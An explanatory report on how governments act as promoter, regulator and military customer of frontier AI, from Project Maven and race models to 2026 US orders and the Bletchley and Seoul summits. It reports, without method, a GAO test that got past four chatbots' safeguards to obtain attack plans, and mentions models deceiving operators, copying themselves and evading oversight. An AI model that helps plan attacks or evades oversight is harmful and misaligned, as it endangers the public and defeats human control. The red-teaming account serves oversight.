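# Government support for AI, military ambitions and the regulation of frontier AI

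## Governments as promoter, regulator and military customer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Governments promote the industry with money, permits and diplomacy, write or sponsor rules for its most dangerous products, and buy the same products for their armed forces and intelligence services. Since 2023 states have made a long series of promises about the safety of frontier AI, at international summits and at home, and have since narrowed or revoked many of them. Over the same years their armed forces adopted the technology in earnest. Whether this military adoption explains the retreat from the safety promises is disputed, and settling the question requires knowing what each part of a government wants and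 what legal means it has to get it.

### One model, many users

A general-purpose model is a program that a developer trains on very large amounts of text, computer code and images until it can answer questions, write software and analyse documents on request. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, and can often retrain it to answer requests that the developer trained it to refuse. Many models now also work as agents, which take a goal and carry out a long series of steps on a computer with little supervision.

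Nobody builds such a model for a single kind of customer. Take the ability to read software and find its flaws. A hospital's technicians can use it to find and patch a hole in the patient-records system. A criminal can use it to find the same hole and hold the records to ransom, and a military cyber unit can use it to enter an enemy's air-defence network. The work is identical until the last step. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), usually cited as Executive Order 14409, covers all three users within a few pages. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, among others, obtain advanced models for their defence. He told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who break into computers with AI. And he gave the National Security Agency (NSA), the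 electronic-intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, a leading part in measuring how well models can attack. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.)

Goods with both civilian and military uses are usually called dual-use. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, compares frontier models with sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, whose export some forty states control under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The comparison is fair but limited. Customs officers can stop a laser at the border, but a model crosses as a file or as an answer on a screen. A laser's manufacturer can also sell a weaker version abroad, whereas the harmless version of a model may differ from the dangerous one only in safeguards that a patient user can get around with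 repeated prompting.

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested four AI models on general sale, once each, without telling the developers. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, every model resisted to some extent, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around the safeguards of all four. Two models produced plans for a vehicle bomb and two for a drone attack on the electricity grid, each in under twelve hours. Experts consulted by GAO judged that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. Single tests do not establish how often the safeguards fail, and outsiders cannot repeat them because GAO withheld its prompts.

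Government agencies buy the same AI models as businesses. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI had opened its GPT-5.6 models to government work through its business version of ChatGPT, weeks after one of those models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack.

### Safety and security

AI safety means preventing harm from an AI system, whoever runs it. A model that recommends a lethal dose of medicine is a safety problem, and so is an agent that acts outside its instructions. Security, in the sense that matters to governments, means protecting a state from its adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence service that steals model weights or a hostile army with better software. Many concerns involve both. For example, a model that can hack into a power station is unsafe whoever uses it, and it also threatens national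 security if an enemy has it.

Safety research serves the public and normally produces published findings that users, competitors and legislators can check. Security officials, however, assume that an adversary is reading, so they classify their findings. A government that starts treating a safety question as a security question may keep running the same tests while far fewer people learn the results.

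Engineers also use "security" to mean protecting the AI system itself against theft and tampering. The Congressional Research Service uses this narrower sense when it describes a shift in American policy from AI safety, such as aligning models to human values, to AI security. A model that is fully protected against theft and tampering can still behave badly.

### What each ministry wants

The promoter is usually a ministry of commerce, industry or science. In the United States it is mainly the Department of Commerce, together with the president's science office. Britain created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for this purpose in 2023, and in China the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does much of the work. These officials want AI developers to invest at home, release products quickly and win customers abroad. They see rules as a burden, though occasionally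 a worthwhile one.

Few countries have a regulator for frontier AI alone. Consumer-protection and data-protection agencies do the work instead, along with bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China or the European Commission's AI Office, and safety institutes, which are government bodies that test frontier models. Regulators first want information, ideally from testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its release (pre-deployment evaluation), and then some power to act on a bad result.

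AI regulators often sit within government departments that also promote the industry. The American safety institute belongs to the Department of Commerce, and when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, he gave it both roles. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, noted that the center was to look for dangers in AI systems, act as industry's main point of contact, and guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

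Defence ministries and intelligence services want early access to the newest AI models, on their own terms. Trump set out the US terms on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He directed agencies to give national-security staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to buy from several vendors. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of a system on which troops depend, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. In exchange, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can offer companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint exercises in attacking the companies' own systems, and better-protected data centres.

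Military buyers also have safety concerns, because they need models that follow instructions as much as hospitals do. Under the same memorandum, systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and "controllable" means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it.

One office can act as both regulator and military customer, even though the government's three roles nominally belong to separate offices with different aims. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA, an official on the military side, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Officials can also have personal influence beyond their formal duties. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its worries about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although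 he does not directly oversee AI testing. Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026 to coordinate policy and made the Director of National Intelligence its chair. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the vice chairs as the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office.

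The European Union splits these roles because it has no army and its treaties leave national security to the member states. The Commission can promote and regulate AI, while national defence ministries buy it.

### The instruments and their force

A government that wants something from a developer, or from another government, can choose among instruments of very unequal strength.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
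|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | The governments that sign, politically but not in law | Nobody; other governments can only complain | A government stops honouring it, or declines to sign the next one |
| Company commitment | The company, by its own word | No court or agency | The company rewrites or drops it |
| Executive order (US) | Federal agencies | The president, through agency heads; courts can block an order that exceeds his powers | Any president can revoke it with a signature |
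| Statute | Companies, agencies or citizens, as its text provides | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | The legislature amends or repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
| Treaty | The states that ratify it | Other parties, and sometimes an international court | A state gives notice and leaves under the treaty's own terms |
| Procurement contract | The buyer and the vendor | Either party, before a court or an appeals board | It expires, or one side terminates it |

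Statutes and treaties are the hardest to undo, and legislators and diplomats also tend to give them national-security exemptions, which exclude military, defence or intelligence uses.

Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly. President Biden signed the first broad American order on AI safety, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump's own order gives outsiders no rights enforceable in court, and the White House specified in it that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. An executive order also cannot repeal a statute. Scientific American reported that when Trump issued an order against state AI laws, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued before a congressional committee that fifty sets of rules would be "anti-innovation", while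 Representative Zoe Lofgren called the order unconstitutional.

Company commitments look weakest of all. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised internal controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that the text puts off legislation, with the remark that it may make sense "over time". In December the companies accepted dates for two of these promises, though missing them would break no law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire the auditor by the end of 2026 and that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January 2027.

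Under the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, developers may decline to hand over a model, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's judgement of it. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected in Breaking Defense (2026) that a company can neither see nor contest the classified test that earns its model the label. The order also gives officials a part in choosing the "trusted partners" who receive a covered model early, and A&O Shearman, another law firm, found no criteria in it for that choice. The prospect of sales gives companies a further reason to cooperate. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described companies pitching safety ideas to the White House in August 2026 to keep federal contracts coming.

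In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling both for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported. The directive, sent by letter, came within days of the administration renouncing licensing for new models. The government published neither the directive nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the 2018 export-control statute as the most likely legal basis. That statute allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence.

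A military customer can set usage rules for AI developers through procurement contracts, without legislation. Federal agencies can end most contracts "for convenience", that is, without showing that the vendor did anything wrong. In the White House memorandum, Trump told national-security agencies to use this power, as far as the law allows, against companies that repeatedly act against his policy, and to apply it to subcontractors too. Agency heads may grant exceptions of at most one year. Crowell & Moring (2026) expected the memorandum's principles to appear as terms in government contracts. Because a company may depend on the income, such terms can bind it more tightly than a summit declaration with dozens of signatories.

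### One model passes through three offices

Suppose an American company has trained a model called Alder. It finds software flaws better than anything before it and gives competent advice on laboratory work with viruses. The company hopes to release it in six weeks and has told all three parts of the government.

The promoter, the regulator and the Pentagon all agree that Alder's weights must not be stolen. The promoter sees the model as an industrial asset, the regulator knows that a thief would remove its safeguards, and the Pentagon does not want a rival army to have it. None of the three would object to guards, background checks or federal help against distillation, the practice of training a copycat model on another model's answers.

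They also agree that somebody should test Alder for cyber and biological dangers before its release, since an early disaster would harm people and reduce sales. But their agreement is limited. The classified testing in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not assess Alder's knowledge of biological viruses. The Congressional Research Service also expects agencies to probe models for both offensive and defensive applications. If Alder discovers an unknown flaw in a common operating system, the regulator will want the manufacturer to fix it, while an intelligence service may prefer to keep the flaw for use abroad.

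Suppose the test results are bad. A safety regulator would publish at least a summary, so that hospitals and other buyers know what they are getting. The Pentagon would rather not reveal what Alder can do, and officials promoting the industry would fear for the company's reputation. There is a similar dispute over real tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished its framework for voluntary testing in August 2026 and did not release it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials told the Commerce Department's testing center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing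 model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy. Other critics in the same story worried that officials would mute findings to please the technology industry. Some secrecy is also prudent, and even GAO, which has no military role, withheld its prompts.

The regulator next asks for a delay. The promoter has reason to oppose this, because each month costs the company revenue and gives foreign competitors time. The June order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware noted that an earlier draft, which Trump abandoned, allowed 90. The military customer wants Alder in service quickly, but it need not object to a delay in public release if its own people already have access, and it might even prefer a few months of exclusive use. A shortened review period alone is therefore poor evidence of military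 pressure.

A government's roles as regulator and military customer conflict most sharply over limits on use. Suppose the company's terms forbid using Alder to select targets or monitor citizens in bulk, and the regulator would like to apply such terms to all developers. The Pentagon's lawyers answer that the law and the chain of command decide what soldiers may do, and that suppliers should not. The roles also conflict over withdrawal, because a regulator wants a developer to be able to recall a faulty model overnight, while a commander whose unit relies on Alder wants a guarantee that it will stay available. A contract clause giving the commander that guarantee would prevent the company from recalling the model on its own authority.

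When a government's roles as promoter, regulator and military customer conflict, which role prevails is a separate question from why. Test results could go unpublished because of pressure from generals, from a commerce ministry worried about investment, or from the developer's lobbyists. A new president may revoke his predecessor's order because he campaigned against it. A record of the regulator's defeats therefore wouldn't show whether military interest caused them or whether the regulator would have lost anyway.

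## Before 2023: military AI strategies and the theory of technology races

The American and Chinese governments included AI in their military plans within three months of each other in 2017, six years before the first international summit on AI safety. AI systems then performed narrow tasks, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph. Chatbots built on general-purpose models became widely used only at the end of 2022, so military interest in AI is older than the technology that the summits addressed.

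### Project Maven and China's plan

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, created Project Maven by signing the memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wanted the armed forces to adopt machine learning much faster in order to keep their lead over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The immediate, more modest problem was that analysts could not watch all of the millions of hours of video that drones had recorded. According to a Department of Defense news report, the team began by training software to detect 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the war against the Islamic State. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the team started with six members and soon had its software in use in that war. It called the result a "frankly incredible success" on the basis of praise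 from military intelligence users, which is weaker evidence than a published error rate.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Most of the plan concerns farms, factories, hospitals, courts and policing. One short section covers military-civilian integration, usually translated as military-civil fusion, Xi Jinping's policy of removing the barriers between civilian and defence research. The State Council told universities, companies and military manufacturers to set up regular channels with each other and to move AI technology in both directions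 between civilian and military use. It listed command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment as military uses.

American officials later cited military-civil fusion as a reason to treat any advanced Chinese AI company as a possible army supplier. The plan does show that Beijing wanted this transfer of technology, but it is poor evidence of how much the army received. In the same plan, the State Council also promised laws, ethical norms and the ability to assess AI security by 2025, so it was acting as promoter, regulator and military customer at once. It justified the effort by saying that other countries were treating AI as a means to protect national security. It also listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses.

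Google supplied some of Maven's software. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* recounts that details of the company's role were circulating among its employees within a year of Work's memorandum. Several thousand of them signed a letter of protest. In June 2018 Google's managers told staff that they would not renew the contract, and the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and losing Google did little to hinder it because many firms could write software that recognises objects.

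### The commission and the chip controls

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on how the United States should respond. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, the founder of Maven, was vice chair. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and American chip-making to be at least two generations ahead of China's. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that other states would comply, but they asked the US government to affirm publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission is hard to classify as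 either a commercial or a military lobby because its leaders came from both backgrounds.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. According to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), the purpose was to keep the Chinese military from using the chips to develop new weapons. The same chip can train a model for a weapons laboratory or an online shop, and an exporter can't reliably know how it will be used. The department therefore restricted the whole class of chips, so Chinese civilian companies lost access as well as the army. The Chinese government was already spending heavily on domestic production, and that year a state-funded company began making chips that, according to the same paper, matched the most advanced in the world.

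### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its rules for weapons that choose their own targets, in November 2012. It revised the directive on 25 January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023), and the Trump administration ordered a further revision in 2026. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The operator could select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but not "any tank of this model".

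Designers of both kinds of weapon must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. The Pentagon does not define "appropriate", and the phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon can therefore comply while selecting its own targets, if people used their judgement earlier in deciding where, when and against what to release it.

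The directive also sets more specific duties. Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or request instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that training, and lawyers must review the weapon against the law of war. Since 2023, developers of weapons with AI have also had to follow the Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020, under which AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These rules allow some risk. According to the directive's glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

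The US Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it, unless the weapon belongs to one of a few exempt classes. The exemptions cover non-lethal means such as jamming, and supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they target equipment and not people. The 2023 revision extended the exemptions to the supervised defence of drones and uncrewed vessels. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the need is urgent. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded the legal review from such waivers. The revised waiver clause omits that exclusion, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews.

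Supporters and critics agree that the revision changed little. An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called it "a clarification, not a major change". Breaking Defense counted 24 pages instead of 15 and found a flowchart and a new working group, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) regretted that the revision did not clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon had again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objected that the directive binds only the Pentagon, and not the police or the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad.

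For frontier AI, two other exclusions are more important, those for autonomous cyber capabilities and for systems that are not weapon systems. The directive does not cover a model that breaks into an enemy's network, and it probably does not cover one that drafts a list of targets for officers to consider, as long as the model is not part of a weapon. The directive also does not ban any category of weapon outright. It sets a procedure for approving weapons, and its strength depends on the three officials who sign the approvals.

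### Consensus in Geneva

Campaigners took their case for international law on autonomous weapons to the United Nations. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human-rights expert, called on states to stop developing lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. In 2014 informal talks began in Geneva among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. The parties then set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017.

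These states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. This slows the talks at every stage, because delegates must all agree on the agenda, the mandate to negotiate and each sentence of a report. In 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. At the review conference of December 2021 many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the United States, Russia and India opposed binding rules, and the conference only extended the talks. In March 2022 Russia objected to the agenda, and delegates had to meet informally. China had declared in 2018 that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. But it defined these weapons so narrowly, as ones that nobody can switch off and that evolve on their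 own, that the ban would have affected few real programmes.

The argument for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. The United States, Russia and China have still not joined the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which other governments concluded outside this forum. A majority vote in Geneva might have produced a treaty by 2022, but most of the states that were building the weapons would probably not have joined it. The group was still at work in 2026.

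### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why governments that all fear an arms race can still fail to prevent one, and most later writers start from that explanation. With no authority above states to enforce their agreements, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. This is the security dilemma. Britain once needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and seize any rival's colonies, whatever British ministers intended. Work's memorandum and the State Council's plan fit this pattern, at least in their wording, since each presents its programme as a response to what others are doing.

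The dilemma is strongest when a state fears that it will hold back while the other side does not, so a state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. Jervis also argued that the dilemma is weaker when defence is easier than attack and when observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, because both defenders and attackers can use a program that finds software flaws. He made two other points that are relevant to the promises made since 2023. Leaders cannot bind their successors, however sincere they are, and even states content with the existing order will find it especially hard to cooperate where a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive in themselves.

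Two states each decide whether to restrain their AI programmes or to race. The table shows the payoffs to one of them, using numbers invented to illustrate the logic.

| Outcome for the state | Starting case | Military benefit of 2 for racing alone | The same, with a penalty of 4 and a 25% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 1 |
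| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the starting case, restraint can hold. A state that expects its rival to show restraint does best to do the same, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3. If it expects the rival to race, racing gives it 2 rather than 0. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a state that is at least two-thirds confident its rival will also show restraint. Jervis calls this structure the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

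If a state that races alone also gains a military lead worth 2, racing is better whatever its rival does (5 against 4, or 2 against 0). In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both states race and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if neither raced. A penalty can prevent this if detection is likely enough. If a racing state loses 4 when caught, and the chance of detection is q, racing alone is worth 5 − 4q, which falls to 4 when q reaches 25%. At exactly that rate, restraint is no better than cheating, and it holds only if each state is certain that the other will not race. At a detection rate of one third, two-thirds confidence is again enough, and above one half, restraint is better whatever the rival does.

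Military interest could also enter the model as fear of being the only state to show restraint. This version leaves out the extra 2 and gives a state −2 instead of 0 if it shows restraint while the other races. Mutual restraint can still hold, but now only if each state is at least 80% sure that the other will show restraint.

The example assumes two equal states that meet only once. In reality, more than two states have AI programmes, they are unequal, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats may suffer for it later. The example leaves out the work of catching cheats and imposing the penalty, which is most of the difficulty with software. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, although a commerce ministry, a regulator, a general staff and the companies would put different numbers in the table. It also treats racing as all or nothing, with no choice about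 how carefully to do it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI, in which the central choice is how much care to take. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

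The number μ measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point on a scale of ten. If μ is 0.5, dropping every precaution outweighs any difference in skill.

In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, not even its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and is now less safe when it does. The two are equal when s = μ/(en). Similar reasoning gives the results for the other two cases, in which x is a team's own capability and Δ is the leader's margin over the runner-up.

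| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

For two teams the formulas give these chances of disaster:

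| Enmity e | Weight of skill μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk rises with enmity between teams and falls when skill carries more weight. Adding teams usually increases the risk too. With enmity e = 1, skill weight μ = 2 and no information, it is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

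Surprisingly, ignorance about capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge in this model, and it is usually safer. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that danger grows the more teams know, but their results contain an exception, shown in the third row. When enmity is low and skill counts for little, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own. These results concern knowledge of who is ahead, so they don't justify hiding safety tests. Teams in the model already know how much danger their precautions leave, while real developers need tests to find out. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement between teams depends on.

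Military rivalry would count as enmity in this model, because a defence ministry's job is to treat a rival's lead as a loss. Commercial rivalry would also count if shareholders saw a rival's lead the same way. The model is therefore a reason to expect less safety from hostile competitors, but it cannot be used to tell whether their hostility is military or commercial.

The model also treats disaster simply. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every competitor receives 0 in a disaster, so the harm falls on all of them equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that, in a later model, the advantage of coming first leads players to deploy early however large the shared catastrophe is. A cautious country that stays out of such a race can still be harmed by a less careful country's accident.

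### Talking about a race

Models of this kind take the race as given. In a footnote, Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but did not mention the possibility that neither would build, and concluded that Britain should.

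Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of an AI race carried risks of its own, in addition to those of an actual race. They accepted that some of the competition was real, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced its ambitions. Both the talk and the race itself, they argued, could encourage developers and governments to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to look for ways of describing AI development that encouraged cooperation.

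*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes the policy that follows from such talk, in which a government avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) A government can pursue one of these priorities without the other. President Biden's administration, for example, restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and issued a safety order for American companies a year later.

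The idea of an AI race is useful to technology companies as well as the military. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. When an official cites China to oppose a rule, the argument may have come from the Pentagon or from a company's lobbyists.

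Some writers deny that the incentives are those of a race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that companies and governments act as if they are racing, but doubts that going fast serves even their selfish interests. If she is right, the illustration above overstates the payoff for racing alone, because a state that wins and then loses control of what it has built would not receive the full 5.

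## 2023–2024: the Bletchley and Seoul safety summits

In 2023, several of the governments keenest to promote AI began to sponsor work on its dangers, even as officials and companies talked of an AI race. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Within weeks, thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ministers could hardly dismiss these fears as theoretical when the companies they hoped to attract had endorsed them.

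In April 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a taskforce that was to build national AI capabilities, encourage adoption and make the technology safe. By autumn the taskforce was working mainly on the dangers of frontier models, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the electronic-intelligence agency, so security officials were involved in British safety work from the start. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, said he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation but would not rush to regulate. Testing and diplomacy suited both aims, since neither required a law that might drive investors away. Sunak's reasons for adopting the policy may have differed from those he gave in speeches.

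### What governments signed

Sunak invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain hosted a second summit in Seoul the following May. The two meetings produced five main texts.

| Text | Who signed | Main undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | To study frontier risks together, develop national policies and meet again in 2024 |
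| Seoul Declaration, 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | To support safety institutes and cooperation between them |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 21 May 2024 | The same eleven | To develop an international network for the science of AI safety |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To work on thresholds for severe risk |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies; four more in February 2025 | To publish a safety framework, and to stop if risks stay too high |

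The countries that signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) agreed that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It was an achievement that China and the United States both signed this description of the problem, a year after Washington had cut off China's supply of advanced chips.

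Governments promised little action in the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed to identify shared risks, build scientific evidence and develop their own policies, which could differ "based on national circumstances". They encouraged developers to be open about how they measured and reduced dangerous capabilities, and said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. No government undertook to test a model, license a developer or forbid anything, and the only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024. The signatories also asked one another to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to rules, so a government that later refused to regulate could still claim to be keeping its word.

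At Seoul the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, with the EU, called AI safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also reproduces the more specific statement ministers made the next day. Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time, but Brazil, China and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the ministers' statement. The ministers said a model could pose a severe risk if it could help people outside government make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself without permission.

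Ministers planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds, though they had only agreed to try to have proposals ready. The leaders who met in Paris in February 2025 adopted no thresholds. The ministers also accepted a duty to set up frameworks for managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which excludes models that an army builds for its own use.

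### What companies promised

The text that companies signed at Seoul is stricter than any that governments signed. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the first sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It was to set these thresholds with input from trusted parties, including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it had chosen them, and make it possible to assess whether a model had crossed one.

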